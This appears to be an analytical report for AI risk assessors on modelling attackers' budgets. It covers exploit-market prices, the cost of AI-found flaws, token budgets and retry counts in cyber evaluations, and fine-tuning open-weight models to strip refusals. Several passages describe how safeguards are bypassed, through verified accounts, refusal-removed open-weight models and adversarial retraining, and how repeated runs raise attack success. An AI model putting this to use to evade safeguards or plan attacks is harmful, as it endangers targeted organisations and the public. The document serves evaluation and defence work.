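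People with a skill can't always reproduce their work in a different laboratory. In the interview, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one technique and then couldn't reproduce it at home, perhaps because the water was different. This is a problem for a group that hires someone to work in a new laboratory. It would matter less if the group used a contractor or a cloud laboratory, because the work would stay where it already succeeds.

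Whether past programmes succeeded also depends on what counts as success. In the 2016 roundtable, the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that South Africa's programme did achieve its main aim of supplying assassins. He adds that a weapon meant only to kill many people may be easier to make than one that meets an army's requirements for precision and predictable effects. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she counts a programme as successful only if it has a tested weapon that could cause mass casualties. Her evidence is therefore most relevant to that outcome, and an assessor worried about a smaller attack shouldn't assume that the same obstacles apply.

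Luca, the podcast's host, also objects that the groups that have tried to make biological weapons were mostly dictatorships and cults, which tend to be bad at running research. If secrecy caused their failures, a future attacker will face the same problem, but if bad management caused them, the next attacker might be better run. Five programmes are too few to separate the two explanations, especially because the secretive ones were often also badly managed.

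A funded group might also decide that the project isn't worth the effort. Philip Egert, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that terrorist groups weigh a difficult and uncertain biological weapon against cheap conventional attacks they already know how to carry out. The comparison with the cheapest alternative therefore applies to whole projects as well as single steps, and a model that saves $39,500 on one step may not change the group's choice of weapon.

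Money can probably replace expertise for a single step that is clearly described and has an easily checked result. It seems much less reliable for a long project in which unexpected problems keep coming up and several specialists have to solve them together. An assessor who assumes a group has $1 million shouldn't also assume it has every skill that $1 million could buy on the open market.

### How AI could make outsourcing easier

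A model that cannot do a step may still help the attacker buy it. It could help turn a vague goal into a specification, explain what a competent result should look like, and point out problems in what the seller delivers. This help addresses the first two of the four conditions, which are the hardest to meet with money alone.

Suppose a buyer has a 30% chance of specifying a task correctly, a 40% chance of being able to check the result, a 50% chance of dividing the work safely and a 50% chance of finding a willing seller. The purchase then succeeds 3% of the time. If a model raises the first two chances to 60% and 70%, the success rate rises to 10.5%, even though the model has done none of the work and hasn't made any seller more willing.

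There is some evidence that models can do part of this. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on selecting and operating specialised biological software. The agents managed the initial interactions, which Lee and colleagues think could lower the expertise needed to use such software. Pannu and colleagues note that general-purpose models have also directed laboratory robots. In both cases the models were instructing machines, which is a different task from commissioning work from a person who can ask questions.

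Ouagrham-Gormley is sceptical because someone who knows nothing about a subject can't tell whether an AI system's suggestions are feasible. She gives the example of a drug-design company whose system listed tens of thousands of molecules that might serve as chemical weapons in an experiment. The company didn't make any of them, and she stresses that the hardest problems start when someone tries to turn an idea into a product. A buyer with such a list would still need an expert to choose from it.

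The 10.5% figure also doesn't account for the risk of using the same model to specify and check the work. If the model misunderstands the task, it may write a bad specification and then approve a bad result for the same reason. An independent check would be better, but a human expert who can provide one costs money and may become suspicious.

Cheaper outsourcing could matter most to an actor who can almost afford to hire a specialist. Suppose the model in the earlier example can't do the step but cuts the specialist's fee from $40,000 to $25,000, because the buyer needs less help defining and checking the work. The actor with $30,000 can now afford the specialist and save five months, if they will spend most of their money and risk exposure. The actor with $1 million saves only $15,000. An assessor who tested only whether the model could complete the step would record no uplift for either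 actor.

A harmless trial could measure this kind of help directly. Novices with and without a model would commission routine laboratory work on a fixed budget, and specialists would score their specifications. The testers could then return results containing deliberate errors and record which novices noticed them.

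## What do exploit prices and criminal service markets show about attackers' budgets?

Besides expertise, attackers can buy finished software or access to someone's network, and some companies that trade in these publish price lists. An assessor can compare those prices with the budget in an actor profile.

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for example to run the attacker's commands on someone else's machine. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Exploit brokers* buy exploits from their developers and resell them. *Access brokers* sell a way into a particular organisation's network, such as a working login. A *ransomware service* supplies criminals with ransomware in return for a fee or a share of the ransom. Software makers also pay people who report flaws to them, through *bug bounties*.

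### Published prices

Exploit brokers historically kept their prices private, according to Fortune (2016), but several now advertise them. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reports that by mid-2024 Crowdfense, one of these brokers, was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Its offers ranged from $10,000 to $9 million. The top price was for a complete attack that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Crowdfense's highest offer in 2019 was $3 million.

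*Want to Make $2 Million Overnight?* (Truță, 2025) reports that Apple doubled its top bug bounty to $2 million in October 2025, and that bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Apple also introduced a $1,000 award for low-impact flaws, according to iClarified's *Apple Doubles Top Security Bounty to $2 Million to Combat Mercenary Spyware*.

For older prices, the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on published figures and interviews with people in the trade.

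| Date | Buyer | Item | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bug bounty platforms | Average reported flaw | $300 to $650 |
| 2017 | Criminals | Exploit for Flash, a browser add-on that no longer exists | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| 2017 | Governments | Most exploits | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| By mid-2024 | Crowdfense | Chrome zero-day | Up to $3 million |
| By mid-2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone zero-day | $5 million to $7 million |
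| October 2025 | Apple | Low-impact flaw | $1,000 |
| October 2025 | Apple | Most serious attacks | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

Criminals who rent what they need can spend far less. For example, the ransomware gang that Murray and colleagues modelled pays its supplier from the ransoms it collects. A budget ceiling can't rule out a service that the attacker pays for afterwards. But this arrangement only suits attackers who expect to make money. A spy or saboteur has no ransom to share and would have to pay in advance.

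Joining a ransomware service can also require a deposit. LockBit asked new affiliates for one bitcoin, which was worth more than $10,000 throughout 2021–2025. That is more than an attacker in RAND's OC2 tier has for a whole operation.

### What an exploit cost to develop

Ablon and Bogart had a development group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They call the group BUSBY. For 159 of the exploits, they could measure how long the developers took to turn a discovered flaw into a working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days.

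The records didn't include the time spent finding the flaw. People involved in exploit development told Ablon and Bogart that a search takes two weeks to three months, and about a month on average. Adding 22 days of development gives about 52 days, or 37 working days. At a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for the employer's other costs, the labour for one exploit costs about $30,000.

This estimate leaves out test equipment and searches that find nothing. If only one search in three succeeded, the same method would give about 80 working days and $64,000.

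The $30,000 is also what an employer would pay, so it isn't directly comparable to the $10,000 of a lone attacker, who does the work themselves and pays no salary. RAND's OC2 attacker is a capable professional with several weeks to work, and 37 working days is about seven and a half weeks. If that attacker were a good exploit developer, they could arguably make an exploit they couldn't afford to buy.

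These figures describe the work of skilled developers before AI models could help much with it. Software has also become harder to attack in some respects. Apple says new protections in the iPhone 17 have made security research more difficult, and gives this as one reason for its larger bounties.

### Turning a price into a difficulty bar

When a capability has a market price, assessors can compare the model with the cheapest alternative by checking that price against the attacker's budget. The model gives the attacker something new only if the price is above the budget. Otherwise, it adds little except savings.

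Suppose an access broker sells a login to a small company's network for $2,000 (an invented figure). An iPhone exploit costs $5 million, the bottom of Crowdfense's range, and a more ordinary exploit costs $100,000, the top of the usual government range in 2017.

| Purchase | Attacker with $10,000 (OC2 ceiling) | Attacker with $1 million (OC3 ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Network access for $2,000 | 20% of the budget | 0.2% of the budget |
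| Ordinary exploit for $100,000 | Ten times the budget | 10% of the budget |
| iPhone exploit for $5 million | 500 times the budget | Five times the budget |

A model that could produce the iPhone exploit would give both attackers something they couldn't buy. If it could produce only the $100,000 exploit, the poorer attacker would still gain something they couldn't buy, but the richer one would only save money. The choice of attacker profile therefore matters most for capabilities priced between the two budgets.

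Both attackers can afford the network access, so the rule suggests that a model that supplies it isn't worrying. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to break into one company. But $10,000 buys access to only five companies, and a model that could get the attacker into fifty for the same money would let them do far more damage.

The attacker also has to be able to afford to run the model. If each run costs $50 and one run in 1,000 produces a working exploit, an exploit costs $50,000 on average. That is half the market price, but still too much for an attacker with $10,000. For the average to fall to $10,000, one run in 200 would have to succeed. An attacker with $1 million could cover the average cost even if only one run in 20,000 succeeded, a success rate a hundred times lower. Both would need a higher success rate if they had other expenses.

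Reusing an exploit lowers the cost per attack. If the ransomware gang spread a $100,000 exploit over 200 attempts in a year, it would pay $500 per attempt. In Ablon and Bogart's data, flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders stayed secret for 1.4 years on average, so a year of use is possible. But a gang that attacks hundreds of businesses is more likely to reveal the flaw than a spy who uses it twice.

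Many attackers don't need a zero-day. According to Ablon and Bogart, many, and perhaps most, operations exploit flaws that are already public in organisations that haven't installed the fix. For a badly maintained target, the assessor should use the price of exploiting a known flaw, which may be close to zero. The price of a zero-day is a better comparison for targets that keep their software up to date.

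### Why list prices can mislead

A published price is usually an offer that may never have led to a sale. Brokers' lists also show what brokers pay developers, and an attacker buying from a broker would presumably pay more.

People in the trade disagree about whether the listed prices are too low or too high. When Crowdfense's list still stopped at $3 million, SecurityWeek reported that a Russian broker, Operation Zero, was offering up to $20 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said that rivals were probably paying more than their lists suggested. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on a list published by another broker, Zerodium. Others told them that brokers and developers commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them.

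One documented sale was for much less than $20 million. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (February 2026) reports that Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components and sold them for up to $4 million. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* identifies the buyer as Operation Zero.

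The sale price was no more than $500,000 per component. Williams may have received much less, because the contracts included later payments for support and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. The comparison with $20 million is loose because he sold components, and the highest offers are usually for complete attacks. He also hadn't paid to develop the components, so he could accept a low price. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

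The case also shows that an attacker's budget reveals little about its access to the market. The contractor meant to sell its software only to the US government and selected allies. Brokers usually resell to government agencies and their contractors, according to 9to5Mac. Operation Zero claims to sell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

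A criminal or terrorist group with $5 million might therefore find that no broker will sell it an exploit at any price. A model could then give the group a capability it couldn't buy, even though the list price is within its budget. Assessors should ask whether anyone would sell a capability to the attacker in question before they dismiss it as already affordable. The Williams case shows that sellers' restrictions sometimes fail, but that failure required an insider willing to steal and a broker willing to buy.

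### What else the price pays for

Exploit buyers are paying partly for secrecy. Fortune reported that Exodus Intelligence, another broker, offered developers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet about what they had sold it. Once a maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a fix, and the exploit stops working against anyone who installs the fix.

Buyers also pay for reliability. Two of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data took two years or more to develop because of reliability problems, and one of these kept working in the laboratory but failing in real use.

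Keeping exploits working also costs money. RAND estimated that one cyber weapons programme would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to maintain at least five working weapons. For exactly five, that would be $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Mobile phones get minor software updates every 20 days on average, and any of these could break an exploit.

An intelligence service that wants to watch someone's phone for months needs all of this, but someone planning a single attack may not. An exploit that works one time in five and will probably stop working next month would be a bad product for a broker, but it could be enough for a gang that attacks hundreds of businesses. An assessor who waits until a model can produce an exploit worth $100,000 to a government could miss one that is already good enough for the gang.

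Prices also depend on demand. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit comes from its value to buyers and the lack of supply, rather than from labour. At their labour rates, $5 million would pay an exploit developer for about 24 years, and a typical iPhone exploit is unlikely to take nearly that long.

The Tor Browser is built on Firefox and hides its users' identities. Someone familiar with the market told Ablon and Bogart that government buyers paid about a hundred times as much for Tor Browser exploits as bug bounties paid for Firefox flaws. They cite an estimate that government and criminal prices are generally about ten times bounty prices, since bounties often pay only for information about a flaw, not a finished exploit. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with how much governments want to identify Tor users than with how hard the browser is to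 attack.

Low demand can also make a dangerous capability look unimportant. An exploit for software that controls water treatment might have few potential buyers, so it could be cheap or have no listed price even if it was hard to make and an attack using it would do serious harm.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Crowdfense's top offer tripled between its 2019 price list and a later one. Phones may have become harder to attack, or customers may have become willing to pay more, and the price alone doesn't show which.

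### What AI-found flaws cost

An assessor comparing a model with the market needs to know what the model costs to use. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) observe that security evaluations usually measure how far a model can get with a generous budget. They cite recent tests of Claude Mythos Preview by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used token budgets in the millions.

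Kassianik and colleagues instead measured the cost of success. They gave models 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, with three runs per puzzle and a spending limit of $2.10 per run on most models. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles, at a reported cost of $1.16 each. This figure appears to include the cost of all three runs for each solved puzzle. Dividing the total cost of $42.47 by the roughly 110 successful runs gives 39 cents per successful run.

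GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were cheap to use, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91% of the runs and Claude Fable 5 refused all of them. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none and solved 86.4%, at a reported $1.45 per puzzle. An attacker could therefore get the low price without bypassing a developer's safeguards.

The $1.16 figure is not comparable to the $30,000 labour cost of an exploit. A competition puzzle is designed to contain a flaw, and the solver knows they have succeeded when they find a hidden string of text, whereas a search of real software might find no flaw, or none that is useful. Kassianik and colleagues also count only the cost of running the model, not the time of anyone who sets up the test or checks the results.

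The cost of finding flaws depends heavily on what counts as a result. Suppose a developer spends $60,000 on model usage and gets 40 reports of possible flaws. Experts confirm that 12 are real, and three lead to working exploits. Model usage then costs $1,500 per report, $5,000 per confirmed flaw or $20,000 per working exploit.

| Result counted | Number | Model cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flaw | 40 | $1,500 |
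| Confirmed flaw | 12 | $5,000 |
| Working exploit | 3 | $20,000 |

If an expert needs two days to check each report, the checking costs about $64,000 at Ablon and Bogart's rates, more than the model cost, and brings the total to about $41,000 per working exploit. Only the $41,000 can be compared with their $30,000, and the comparison is still imperfect because the $30,000 leaves out failed searches. An attacker who can check the reports themselves avoids most of the extra cost, but someone without that skill might not be able to use the reports.

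### Measuring the fall in cost

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that treats the cost of an attack as the main thing to measure. On this view, a model can be dangerous just by making an expensive stage cheap enough for more people to attempt the attack, even if human experts could already do everything the model does.

Suppose an attack costs $120,000, with $100,000 going to an exploit and $20,000 to everything else. A model that cuts the cost of the exploit by 90% reduces the total to $30,000, while one that cuts the other costs by 90% only reduces it to $102,000. Reporting both as a "90% saving" would hide a large difference in who could now afford the attack.

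This approach can also reveal changes that fixed tiers miss. If the total falls from $120,000 to $30,000, a group with $50,000 can now afford the attack. An assessor who tested only budgets of $10,000 and $1 million would see no change, because an attacker with $10,000 still can't pay and one with $1 million already could.

Market prices could make such a calculation less subjective, especially for stages that attackers commonly buy, such as an exploit or access to a network. Stages that a group normally does itself, such as choosing which files to steal, may have no market price, so the assessor would have to estimate the labour instead.

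To meet Meta's 2026 threshold, a model has to match a month or more of work by an expert team for much less money or time. At Ablon and Bogart's rates, a month of work costs $35,000 for a team of two and $175,000 for a team of ten. An assessor has to decide how large the team is and how big a cost saving counts as "much less".

Whether an ordinary exploit meets Meta's threshold could depend on the size of the team. Ablon and Bogart's figure of 37 working days is more than a month for one person, but less for two people who can share the work. Since Meta refers to teams, its threshold seems aimed at flaws that are harder to find than the typical one in Ablon and Bogart's data.

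Meta's threshold, unlike the comparison with a budget, applies even if the attacker could have bought the same thing. A capability could therefore count as dangerous when it would save a rich group only a small part of its budget. The threshold is also less sensitive to demand, because a month of expert work on obscure industrial software counts the same as a month of work on an iPhone.

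## How do token limits, repeated attempts and elicitation effort represent an attacker's resources?

An attacker who runs a model instead of buying an exploit pays for *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers usually charge by the token, so a *token budget*, which limits how much a model may read and write during a task, also limits spending. Most automated tests have a token budget. Like the number of attempts and the software tools, it reflects an unstated assumption about the attacker's resources.

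The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the same kind of hacking puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues used. Its usual settings correspond roughly to the attacker's resources as follows.

| Setting | Resource it stands for | AISI's usual puzzle test |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget for each run | Money | 2.5 million tokens |
| Number of runs per puzzle | Persistence | Five for recent models, ten for older ones |
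| Elicitation | Technical skill | Simple software around the model |

Five runs use at most 12.5 million tokens in total, so the test represents an attacker who gives up on a puzzle after using that many. AISI doesn't claim that a real attacker would stop there. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the low limit makes results comparable over time but understates what current models can do.

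Readers often can't tell what kind of attacker a published test represents. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 60 published sources of results on five well-known benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Of these sources, 69% gave no token budget, 56% didn't give the number of runs per task, and 93% gave no cost limit.

### What larger budgets revealed

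McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, reported results for ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking puzzles. Each model had five runs per puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per run, 20 times the usual limit. When a run grew too long for the model to handle at once, it replaced its earlier work with a summary and continued. The testers' software showed the model whether it had solved the puzzle.

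Success rates rose steadily with the token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the 71 puzzles (roughly six) took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million limit, so these scores are lower bounds.

AISI also estimated how long a task the models could handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. For the best models, the length of task they complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one because, in May 2026, the longest puzzle in the set would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six puzzles would have taken eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer puzzles, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any puzzle it tested.

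The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If task length doubled every 80 days at the lower budget, it would double every 50 days at the higher one. An assessor who keeps the small budget to make results comparable could therefore underestimate both what an attacker can do now and how quickly that is growing.

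The reason seems to be that longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, doubling the time a person would need raises the tokens a model needs by roughly 60% to 100%. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so at 2.5 million they would all have failed, however many runs they had.

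With up to 100 million tokens, the best version of Claude Mythos Preview finished this attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. At GPT-5.5's rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once. However, the test represents an attacker who already has access to the network and faces no active defences.

### What a run costs

AISI first reported the 8% figure in March 2026, in a study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its own private cyber tasks with large budgets, AISI with up to 50 million tokens and Irregular with up to 1,000 turns (a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives these costs:

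| Tests | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| AISI, average | About $10 |
| AISI, most expensive run | Under $60 |
| Irregular, easier tasks | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular, medium and most hard tasks | Up to $20 on average |
| Irregular, a few harder tasks | Close to $100 on average |

At these prices, hardly anyone able to run such an attack would have to stop at 2.5 million tokens for lack of money, so that limit doesn't seem to represent a poor attacker. The amateur in RAND's lowest tier has $1,000, enough for 16 runs at the price of AISI's most expensive one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that assessors can use results at low budgets to learn about misuse by less-resourced actors, and results at high budgets to learn about well-resourced ones. That makes sense as a general rule, but an amateur could afford both ends of the range on these tasks.

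The average cost per run may understate the cost of attempting a very hard task. A run can end early if the model succeeds, but on a very hard task most runs fail and may use the whole budget, so each could cost closer to $60 than to $10. Token counts also don't convert into dollars at a fixed rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives AI agents a target of 100 million tokens per task, and that count includes stored text that the model reads again at each step. Providers usually charge much less for stored text than for new text, so two runs with the same token count can have very different prices.

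Extra tokens also bring diminishing returns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

An attacker who can make many attempts would care more about the average cost per success. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very short runs rarely succeed, while very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose a model performs like this:

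| Limit per run | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 20 million tokens | $6 | 10% | $60 |
| 50 million tokens | $12 | 12% | $100 |

A single run is most likely to succeed at the largest limit, but an attacker with little money would do better to stop each run at 20 million tokens and start again. An assessor who tested only the 50-million-token limit would overestimate what a success costs this attacker.

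### From dollars to runs

At $10 a run, a budget of $10,000 (the ceiling of RAND's OC2 tier) buys 1,000 runs. If each run has a 1% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 runs, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000.

The success rate an attacker needs per run therefore depends heavily on the budget. An attacker with $1,000 has an even chance of succeeding at a task if the model succeeds in about 0.7% of runs, while an attacker with $10,000 needs only 0.07%.

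A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of failing all five runs of a typical test and scoring zero. The attacker with $1,000 would still have a 63% chance of success on the same task. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester would need 299 runs, which would cost about $3,000. Testing all 71 puzzles this way would cost over $200,000. That may be too much for a routine test, but a tester could afford 299 runs on each of the few tasks that look like bottlenecks.

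More runs can't always make up for runs that are too short. Some of AISI's puzzles took more than 10 million tokens to solve, so an attacker who spent $10,000 on runs of 2.5 million tokens might never solve them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, where a model completes tasks by typing commands, ten runs did better only once the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens. At 10 million, splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the success rate from 66% to 72%.

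On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with the budget split into ten short runs than with one long run. Splitting the budget generally helped newer models less, because they can do more with a long run. An assessor should therefore record the limit per run as well as the attacker's total spending.

### Recognising success

Converting dollars into a number of runs assumes that the attacker can tell which run succeeded. In a hacking puzzle, finding the hidden string of text shows that a run succeeded. All of AISI's cyber results come from tests in which the model learned whether it had succeeded, so they don't show what would happen without that information.

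McFadyen and colleagues did compare the two conditions on other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, letting models keep submitting new answers raised their success rate by about 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by only about 9 when they didn't. On three of the five benchmarks, the difference in eventual success was not statistically significant.

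Even the 9-point gain is a generous estimate of what an attacker would achieve, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. This assumes that the attacker can pick out the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million improved the average score by only 0.3 points, and every model stopped improving within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget into ten runs, the share of questions with at least one answer scoring above the median rose from 50% to 78%. More compute did produce better answers, but they would only benefit a user who could tell them from the bad ones, which a doctor might be able to do but a patient probably couldn't.

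The same problem could limit how much extra compute helps a novice in biology. In a 2025 study by OpenAI, a model answered multiple-choice questions about biological threats many times, and the researchers took its most common answer, but this didn't improve its score. Voting only helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and it adds no outside check. The result applies to questions with short answers, so it may not hold for long tasks in which a model can run software and look at the output.

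Checking can also cost more than the tokens. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using models to look for weaknesses in a copy of AISI's own research platform. One model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

Someone else with £1,000 might not be able to do the same, because AISI also had experienced engineers who knew the system. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it produced many reports of serious flaws that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Senior engineers spent so much time sorting through these reports that the method became the most labour-intensive. An agent that tried out its ideas on the running system gave clearer results, because an attack that reaches forbidden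 data has clearly worked. An attacker without expert staff could use that method too, if they could accept being noticed.

### When failures attract attention

AISI's advanced monitoring system flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials, while a basic commercial system flagged nothing. The number of attempts an attacker can make on a live target therefore depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's money.

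The next table compares three cases. In each, the first run has a 1% chance of success and every run costs $10. In the second case, the runs are so similar that 100 of them are equivalent to only 10 independent runs. In the third, each failed run has a 2% chance of alerting the target and ending the attack.

| Runs | Cost | Independent runs | Similar runs | Failures may alert the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
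| 10 | $100 | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | $1,000 | 63% | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | Over 99.9% | 27% | 34% |

If failures can alert the target, spending $10,000 instead of $1,000 raises the chance of success by only two percentage points. No amount of money would raise it above 34%. For such an attacker, the assessor should focus mainly on the model's success rate in the first few dozen runs.

The middle case uses a formula from a 2025 OpenAI study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They replace the number of tries, k, in the retry formula with k^α, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α). If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a lower value means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for α.

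Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their model's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that it would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries offline, for example when searching published source code for flaws. On a live system, needing that many tries would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. An assessor could therefore assume many runs for finding a flaw and few for using it against a target, even with the same attacker and budget.

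### Spending on attack and defence

Defenders can buy tokens too. In their July 2026 study, Kassianik and colleagues compared the effect of extra spending on attack and defence tasks. The attack tasks were the 39 competition puzzles, and the defence tasks were 31 questions from a public training exercise in which the model searches a company's records to work out how intruders got in and what they did.

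Kassianik and colleagues used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task instead of the usual $2.10.

| Model | Attack: score at $0.80 and at full budget | Gain in points | Defence: score at $0.80 and at full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, 74.4% | 18.8 | 91.3%, 93.9% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1%, 86.3% | 10.3 | 73.0%, 73.0% | 0.0 |
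| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, 94.0% | 2.6 | 74.1%, 81.0% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9%, 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8%, 77.8% | 4.0 |

Attackers seem to gain more from extra money than defenders do, but the evidence comes mainly from two models. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence, since it had already solved nearly all the attack puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Pro's zero on attack means little, because its limit in that test was only $0.75. Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence.

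Kassianik and colleagues argue that an attacking model can use extra money to explore further and recover from false starts, while a defending model often spends it on more searches after missing the crucial record. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on the defence tasks from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score by less than one point.

The defence results are also harder to interpret because the exercise has been public since 2017 and some models may have memorised parts of it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned at least half the points without access to the records. The comparison is a reason to test how much attackers gain from a larger budget, but it isn't strong evidence that defenders can't keep up by spending more.

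### Skill in using a model

METR's template for developers' safety policies lists some of the skilled work involved in elicitation: trying several *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work), training the model to use tools, and reading records of its runs to look for simple failures. An attacker who can't do this work may get much less out of the same model.

Money can partly make up for a lack of skill. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, with time limits of up to 32 times the original. With a fixed time limit, some scaffolds did much better than others, but most of the difference disappeared when the models had more time. The better scaffolds seem mainly to have made the models faster. If hacking tasks work the same way, an unskilled attacker who can pay for longer runs might do nearly as well as a skilled one.

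The methods in AISI's large-budget tests are also fairly easy to copy. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept them simple, using more tokens, automatic summaries and repeated answers. They describe their results as a lower bound on what a more elaborate set-up could achieve. An assessor can therefore assume that an attacker with moderate programming skill could match these results, and that a team of specialists might get more from the same models.

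An attacker also needs access to a model that will cooperate. GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused most of Kassianik and colleagues' attack puzzles and scored 9.4%, but it scored 87.2% after the researchers' account passed a verification check by OpenAI. No model gained nearly as much from extra spending. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two tests, and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored slightly lower after the check. Even so, a verified account may help some attackers more than a larger token budget would, and few tests specify which kind of account the attacker has.

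### Paying to retrain an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, an attacker needs no account and can change the model itself. Wallace and colleagues studied this before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. They trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible at harmful biology and cyber tasks, then compared it with other models. They did not release the retrained versions.

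Their attacker is described in unusual detail. It has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours", or at least $1 million. On RAND's scale, that budget is at or above the maximum for a criminal syndicate. The attacker can't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

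Even so, the retrained model generally scored below o3, an OpenAI model from earlier that year:

- In biology, it improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused harmful requests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.
- In cyber tasks, it improved only slightly on professional-level puzzles, by an amount that could be due to chance. It completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of getting more from the model added at most four percentage points.

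OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches the threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

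The attacker in this study has $1 million for computing and a team that can retrain a model, so unlike the attacker in the biology threshold, they aren't a novice, at least with AI. But a novice could use the retrained model if another group paid for the training and published the result. Wallace and colleagues note that modified versions of other open-weight models, with their refusals removed, are already public. A novice can download one of these without paying for the training. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone would pay to retrain the model and share it, not only whether the attacker in the profile could afford to.

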